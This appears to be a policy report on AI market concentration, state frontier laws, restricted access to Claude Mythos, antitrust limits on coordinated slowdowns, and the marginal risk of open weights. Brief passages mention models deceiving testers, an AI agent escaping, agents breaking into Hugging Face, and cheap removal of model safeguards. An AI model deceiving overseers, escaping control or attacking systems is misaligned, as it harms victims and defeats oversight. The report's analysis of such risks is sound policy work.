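The 25% figure exaggerates the burden on a small company that trains frontier models. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million in early 2024, so such a company must raise much more from investors than it earns from customers. The fixed cost of $5 million is at most 5% of the cost of that run. It would do far more damage to companies that build modest AI products, if the rule covered them.

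Published estimates for frontier rules are mostly below $5 million. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called that far too low, and one chief executive put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company. A cost of $815,500 is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 4% for one with $20 million. Audits and better security would cost more than reporting.

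Estimates for the European Union's AI Act, which also regulates many ordinary uses of AI, are more worrying for small companies. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The developer of a frontier model would hardly notice that expense, but it might lead a small supplier of hiring software to abandon its product.

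The market for frontier models was already concentrated before any of these laws took effect, so the laws can't have caused it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes a market in which a few companies pay for the initial training and many smaller ones adapt the results, because most organisations can't afford to train their own models. But a rule could still prolong the concentration. If training became cheap enough for newcomers, a compliance cost that hardly mattered before might keep them out.

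### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how rules affect competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It covers companies of all sizes and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that provide websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors' computers each site contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook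 gained the most.

By the end of the year, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, which regulators had criticised most, concentration rose by 25% at first and was still 6% higher in December. The short-run result is more reliable, because three quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the deadline. The later recovery is harder to interpret, because vendor use had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean control group. Websites may also have stopped worrying about fines, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

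This study is a good guide to how customers might choose an AI supplier. A hospital afraid of legal trouble may prefer a model from Google to one from a start-up, just as websites kept Google's tools. It is a much weaker guide to how many companies will train frontier models, because a website can drop a vendor in minutes and a new vendor doesn't need the huge data centre that a frontier developer does.

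Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a larger effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that many of the missing apps would have been popular. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

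Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attributed most of the disappearances to Google, which was removing old and low-quality apps at the time. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March, eight weeks before enforcement of GDPR began. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the law applied there too. This is a serious objection to the claim that GDPR removed a third of all apps, but it does less damage to the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues also had data from Apple, where the number of new apps fell by about half as well. Something other than GDPR that affected both stores, such as a maturing market, could still explain part of that fall.

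One person can write an app, so a modest legal cost can determine whether it gets made. Hardly anyone would abandon a frontier model over such a cost. The study is more relevant to the thousands of small companies that build products on other companies' models, and it would matter a great deal if safety duties applied to them.

GDPR was meant to protect privacy rather than prevent a catastrophe. Any rule with a high fixed cost can favour large companies, including the rules on hiring software or surveillance that the harm-focused camp wants. Such rules can also achieve less than hoped. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in how many let outside companies track their users. A few large companies still dominated that tracking.

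### Whom the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have tried to avoid burdening small companies by combining a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a company's duties depend on both:

| Company | Main duties in California |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments; report serious incidents |
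| Trains such a model but has less revenue | Publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses; report serious incidents |
| Trains only smaller models, or adapts someone else's | None under this law |

A start-up that adapts a frontier model stays exempt because the law covers only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute but now defines them by revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research.

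Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds but also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit is probably the most expensive requirement in the three laws, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to pay for it.

Very few models are large enough to trigger the strictest safety rules. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three known models, made by xAI and OpenAI, had used more than 10^26 FLOP. About 15 others had used between 10^25 and 10^26, enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not the American ones. These counts are probably too low, because outsiders often have to guess how much compute a developer used.

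A small company that is exempt from the paperwork still needs chips to compete. SB 53 therefore also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funds the work. In the long run, the cluster might do more for competition than any exemption threshold.

### How the burden can still reach small companies

Large developers and their customers can pass duties on through contracts. The law firm Shumaker expects the Illinois law to have "significant" downstream effects on vendor contracts and on the checks that businesses make before buying software (*Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. To meet those deadlines, the developer may require every company that uses its model to report problems even sooner. A bank that receives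 an audited safety plan from one supplier may also start to expect one from an exempt start-up.

The laws could also cover more companies over time without any new vote. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of their developers will probably have less than $500 million in revenue and so face only the lighter duties. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that a state department must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators removed an earlier clause that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation.

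A start-up could lose its exemption by taking investment from a large company. The revenue test includes the revenue of a company's affiliates, which could include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. If a court read "affiliates" that broadly, a start-up with almost no revenue of its own could have the full duties because of who funded it. Anti-monopolists might like this because it would discourage start-ups from relying on the technology giants, but few other investors can pay for a frontier training run.

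### Early access to Claude Mythos

A company can also gain an advantage by getting a powerful model before its competitors. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

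The security reason for restricting Mythos was strong, because it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and attackers could have used the same ability. The independent developer Simon Willison noted that some of the flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

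Limiting access to the model did little to protect Anthropic from its main rivals, since Google and Microsoft were among the first to get it. The limits probably had more effect on competition between the organisations that wanted to use the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use a tool that a smaller security firm couldn't buy. Anthropic chose most partners because a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours organisations that are already large.

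There appear to be no published figures on how much business smaller firms lost. As alternatives, Anthropic sold a security product based on its weaker public models and offered trusted security teams some of the tools it had developed for the project. But it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities, which were available to about 200.

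Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, both gained and lost. Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and it included the Linux Foundation from the start. But checking and fixing the flaws that models find is now the slow part of the work. A maintainer without access to Mythos could receive a long list of flaws from someone who has it, and have to check and fix them without its help. Anthropic said it was discussing with outside organisations how to review and repair much more open-source code.

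Other countries lost some control over their own security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that American restrictions encourage other governments to build their own models or rely on open ones. British companies including BAE Systems have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If many countries do the same, the restrictions will have created new competitors, some of them not subject to American safety rules.

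Early access becomes a bigger advantage when the government helps choose who gets it, as it does in the 2026 federal review. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes participation as a competitive asset. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) warns of a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies could get through.

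Much of the unfairness is avoidable. RUSI asks who decides on access, by what published criteria, and how someone left out can object. Anthropic could answer those questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could also let a trusted organisation run the model on software that small companies submit, to help them find flaws without giving them the model. A small security firm that wanted to use Mythos for its own customers would still be at a disadvantage, because giving every such firm direct access would make misuse or theft more likely.

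### Whether fewer companies are safer

Some people focused on catastrophic risk would accept a concentrated market because a few companies are easier to watch than many. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that European regulators have probably already been relying on having only a few companies to watch. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

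Having more developers can raise the chance that at least one fails disastrously. Suppose each has a 2% chance of such a failure in a given year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 10% with five developers and about 64% with 50.

Anti-monopolists would answer that a company too important to fail wouldn't stay so careful, because regulators might overlook its faults. In this example, each of the five companies would have to become about nine times as likely to fail, at 18% a year, before the five together were as dangerous as the 50. That is a large increase, but the comparison leaves out how bad each failure is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that when healthcare and finance rely on a few models, a flaw in one can disrupt a whole sector.

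There are already signs that large developers are hard to supervise. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. CSIS observes that the same few companies advise regulators in Europe and the American states. But the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026, so at least one leading company was not yet too important to stop. That could change as more essential services depend on each model.

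Governments could require hospitals, banks and public agencies to be able to switch quickly to another company's model. A regulator could then suspend one model without shutting down the services that used it. This would need at least two or three independent developers with spare computing power, which is far fewer than 50.

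## Agreements among AI companies to slow down, and antitrust law

Having two or three developers is useful only if each makes its own decisions. Antitrust law protects that independence by forbidding competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown of AI development would be such a limit, whatever its purpose. But leading developers say they can't safely slow down alone, so the measure that some of them consider most useful against a catastrophe may be illegal.

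### Why each company keeps going

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the companies, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing together.

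A promise to slow down would not be enough, because each company would still gain by breaking it. The companies would also need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. With a 2-point penalty, A would get 3 points for slowing and 2 for racing if B slowed, or 0 for slowing and −1 for racing if B raced. B would face the same choice, so both companies would slow.

Less might be enough if the companies feared a disaster for their own sake. Suppose this fear cut the reward for racing against a slow rival from 4 to 2. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it had good evidence that the other had done so.

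The first table also describes two companies that fix prices, if "slow" means keeping prices high and "race" means cutting them. Companies gain in the same way from fixing prices as from agreeing to slow down, so a judge can't tell the two agreements apart by looking at the companies' incentives. But customers lose from high prices, whereas the public might gain from safer AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is why the plan might work as a safeguard against catastrophe, but it also gives antitrust lawyers a reason for suspicion.

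### How American courts judge an agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or simply to restrict output, are illegal per se, which means they are illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to competition, such as a better product. Evidence that an agreement made the public safer does not clearly count as a benefit to competition.

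Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated pause as a restriction of output and condemn it automatically. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the more lenient rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some things to compete at all. AI companies could argue that building frontier models safely also requires cooperation, though the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

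The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry that believes it is an exception has to persuade Congress.

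Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because a catastrophe would largely harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But that doesn't distinguish AI from engineering, since most people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire its engineers. The potential scale of an AI disaster is a better distinction, though the 1978 ruling contains no obvious exception for it.

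Judges have good reasons to be wary when competitors agree to hold back a technology. In 1980, American makers of steel tubing for electrical wires feared that a fire-safety association would approve a plastic alternative. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, an agreement that made the public less safe.

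### Safety information and release dates

Companies can cooperate on safety without limiting what they sell. If one developer tells others how it caught a model deceiving its testers, all of them can still release whatever they like. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Many AI incident reports would be similar to that kind of information. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

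Release dates and training schedules are much riskier to share. A company that knows its rival will launch nothing before March can delay its own launch without losing customers, even if neither has promised anything. An incident report that describes how an AI agent escaped helps everyone fix the flaw. If it also mentions that the developer has postponed its next model until March, rivals learn that they can slow down too. An independent body could collect the reports and remove commercial plans from them before passing them on.

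A coordinated pause requires more than information. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares the legal risk of three versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
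- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.
- The companies formally promise one another to pause. This is the riskiest version.

Checks and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. In the example of A and B, the 2-point penalty that persuades both to slow down would also be the most useful clause for a plaintiff to present as evidence.

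### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei published his proposal on 12 September 2026. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, he wrote, and within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

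1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step creates the antitrust problem. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

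Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work to give the public confidence in its safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Amodei and Altman could both be right about the law, because companies probably don't need a waiver to compare safety tests but may well need one to agree on how fast to improve their models.

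Politicians and critics of corporate power were hostile. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would probably keep its lead. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly.

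The companies may also now be asking for much more than a waiver for certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

President Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that went further and agreed to slow down could not rely on the president's goodwill as a defense in an antitrust case. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that federal officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a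 scheme to raise prices did not give the oil companies involved immunity.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege an illegal agreement to slow improvements to competing products, and want to represent subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times the loss. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, treble damages would be $360 million.

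The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and say the companies made their agreement "in public". They also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, but have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

Stan notes that they do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. They don't have to, because under the 1978 ruling a sincere concern for safety would not excuse an agreement to suppress competition. They also accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

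The subscribers will probably find it hardest to prove that the companies made an agreement. Competitors can lawfully make similar decisions on their own, and an executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised to delay a model. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the companies were working together, but they may have been discussing safety methods rather than the pace of development. The subscribers would also have to show that they received less for their money.

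The plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. If a court accepts this, lawyers may advise other companies not to ask in public whether a safety plan is lawful, and regulators would learn less about what competitors discuss. The case appears to have no reported ruling so far. All four companies are also defendants in Public Citizen's November lawsuit, so they face one group of plaintiffs who object to a slowdown by agreement and another who want a court to order a halt.

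### Four ways to slow down

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether joint decisions to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would still help. At least one would accept an exemption, while another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted selected replies and gave no counts, so the replies are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

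| Option | Who could abuse it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Companies that let safety talks drift into prices or release dates | Mainly officials in the meetings, if the law puts them there |
| Agency review of a specific plan | Companies that describe the plan misleadingly; officials who favour one applicant | Rivals and customers, who can read the published letters and still sue |
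| Slowdown ordered by government | Officials who want to hurt a critic or help an ally | Courts and the public, if the order and its reasons are published |
| Pause by one company | A company that presents an ordinary delay as a safety measure or keeps training in secret | Employees and outside evaluators with enough access |

#### An exemption

An antitrust exemption gives companies the most certainty but prevents the lawsuits through which customers might expose a cartel. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring officials to attend the companies' meetings, requiring the minutes to be published, and setting an end date for the exemption. In 2020, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision during the pandemic.

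Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). It is unclear whether the final law will include it. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of threat information. An exemption this narrow would be hard to abuse, but it would mostly protect cooperation that is already fairly safe legally, and it would not cover agreements to slow down.

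The companies also sell their models in Europe, so they must comply with European Union competition law as well as American law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in a law journal article also called *AI & Antitrust*, examined how AI developers could cooperate on safety without breaking EU competition law. That law can permit a restrictive agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. But Constantin observed that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. Since 2004, companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

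#### Agency review

A company can send the US Justice Department a written plan and ask whether the department would sue over it. Companies planning a pause would have to say exactly what triggers it, what ends it and what they will tell one another. The review can also be quick, as in 2020, when the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days. But a favourable letter would not stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing, so the process suits joint testing better than a pause that could cost customers a great deal.

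The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents asked for protection for joint AI safety work. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines since, and experts at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion in November were still asking them for guidance.

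#### A government order

Felstead considers a law passed by Congress the cleanest solution, though the least likely to happen soon. If the law required developers to stop when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, they would be complying with it rather than conspiring. This option fits the 1978 ruling best, because elected legislators would decide when competition had become too dangerous. The law would not apply to developers outside US jurisdiction.

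Amodei moved towards this approach in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of AI development and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

#### Pausing alone

A company can delay its own model without anyone's permission. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could make companies' separate decisions to slow down more credible, because rivals would no longer have to rely on each company's own statements.

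The antitrust risk of such a commitment depends partly on its wording. A company that announces it will hold back any model that fails a published test is making its own decision, and others can lawfully choose to copy it. If it instead says it will slow down only if its competitors do, it is less likely to be overtaken, but a court could more easily read the statement as an offer to collude. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

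## Limits on publishing model weights and research

A company that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't take them back. The case for banning publication depends on the weights' marginal risk, because a ban protects nobody if attackers can already do the same damage without them.

Research findings raise a similar problem. A paper can teach attackers something new, but it can also tell defenders what to repair.

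### Why nobody can recall weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards or switch the model off. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that after an open release, the developer can ask websites to stop offering the model, but people who already have it can keep using and sharing it. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce, and criminals can easily ignore them.

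The Llama 2 experiment showed that users can cheaply remove safeguards from open weights, and much more capable open models still have weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The testers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

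Safeguards can be removed from closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to an OpenAI model for less than $0.20, through the service that lets customers adapt it. OpenAI can change its service after such a discovery, but Zhipu can't change the copies on other people's computers.

Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who use open weights rent computers from a cloud company. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies specialising in hosting these models know which ones they are running and could help with monitoring. But that opportunity may not last long for any given capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites the organisation's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

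### What open weights make possible

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Its doctors don't have to show the company identification, and the company doesn't keep their conversations for 30 days. Open weights therefore protect privacy better than any promise a company can make about its records, but they give the same protection to someone planning an attack.

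Scientists need weights for some research into how models work and fail. When a developer retires an old version of a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Safety filters can also interfere with legitimate work, such as simulating how people insult each other online. Even with the weights, researchers usually need a model's training data to find out where its bias came from, and few developers publish that data.

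Open models can also be much cheaper. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated attacks on a company network. A long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model that got equally far. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but did less well. Low prices matter most to people who could never train a model. Gomes cites a count that found AI chips in the public cloud regions of only 30 countries. In other countries, governments and companies can download a small model and adapt it to a local language.

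Open weights do less about concentration further up the supply chain, among the companies that train models and design chips.

Defenders sometimes need a model without a company's restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed American models refused to analyse the attackers' code, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

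### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wanted people who warn about open models to compare them with what attackers already have. Their method has six steps, and one of their worked examples is a model that searches software for security flaws:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out. A lone hacker, a criminal gang and a government have very different resources.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models. Hackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free, and they need only one flaw that works.
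3. Work out the existing defences. Companies search their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated this search with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell attackers from defenders.
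5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They could use the same models on their own systems, which they can examine more fully than an outsider can.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones here were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not lose ground as models improved.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that open models at the time added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. The same method gave a very different answer for fake sexual images of real people, so it doesn't favour openness by design. Open models had made such images much easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and defences looked difficult. The paper also examined seven earlier studies of misuse. Six left out part of this analysis, so they could not show on their own that open models had increased the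 danger.

The answer for hacking needs revising in 2026, mainly at the fourth and sixth steps. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that someone breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is much better evidence of harm than anyone had in 2024, but it doesn't show how much the model helped, because a skilled attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

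The estimated risk of releasing a model can depend heavily on what the model is compared with. GLM-5.3 adds a lot of risk compared with the tools of 2024, but a new model of equal ability adds very little, because attackers already have GLM-5.3. If every developer compares its model only with the latest release, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each release makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. After 20 releases, the attack is about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date.

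Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't detect dangers nobody has thought of, and that it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on release day can go out of date, since users may retrain the model or find new ways around its safeguards. Most evaluations still omit a systematic comparison with existing tools.

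### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Biology has one unusually good comparison of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

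Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off. That makes the trial a fair guide to what beginners could have done with an equally capable open model.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical detail, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

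The AI group did show signs of a smaller advantage. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers recorded. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

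These results are good evidence against the claim that any beginner with a mid-2025 chatbot could make a virus. They are weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because only nine people finished the central tasks. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed the effect.

The trial is also a poor guide to models released since. Wrong technical answers held the AI group back in 2025, and a better model might not make those mistakes. A model that still can't teach a beginner to handle cells might help a trained biologist, who already has that skill. To keep the evidence current, researchers would have to repeat the trial with new models and with more experienced people, and each repetition would take months.

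### How far open models trail closed ones

Restrictions on a closed model can delay attackers only until an open model catches up. Several groups, including Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have estimated how long that takes by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. Epoch AI's estimate for hacking appears in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

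| Estimate | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

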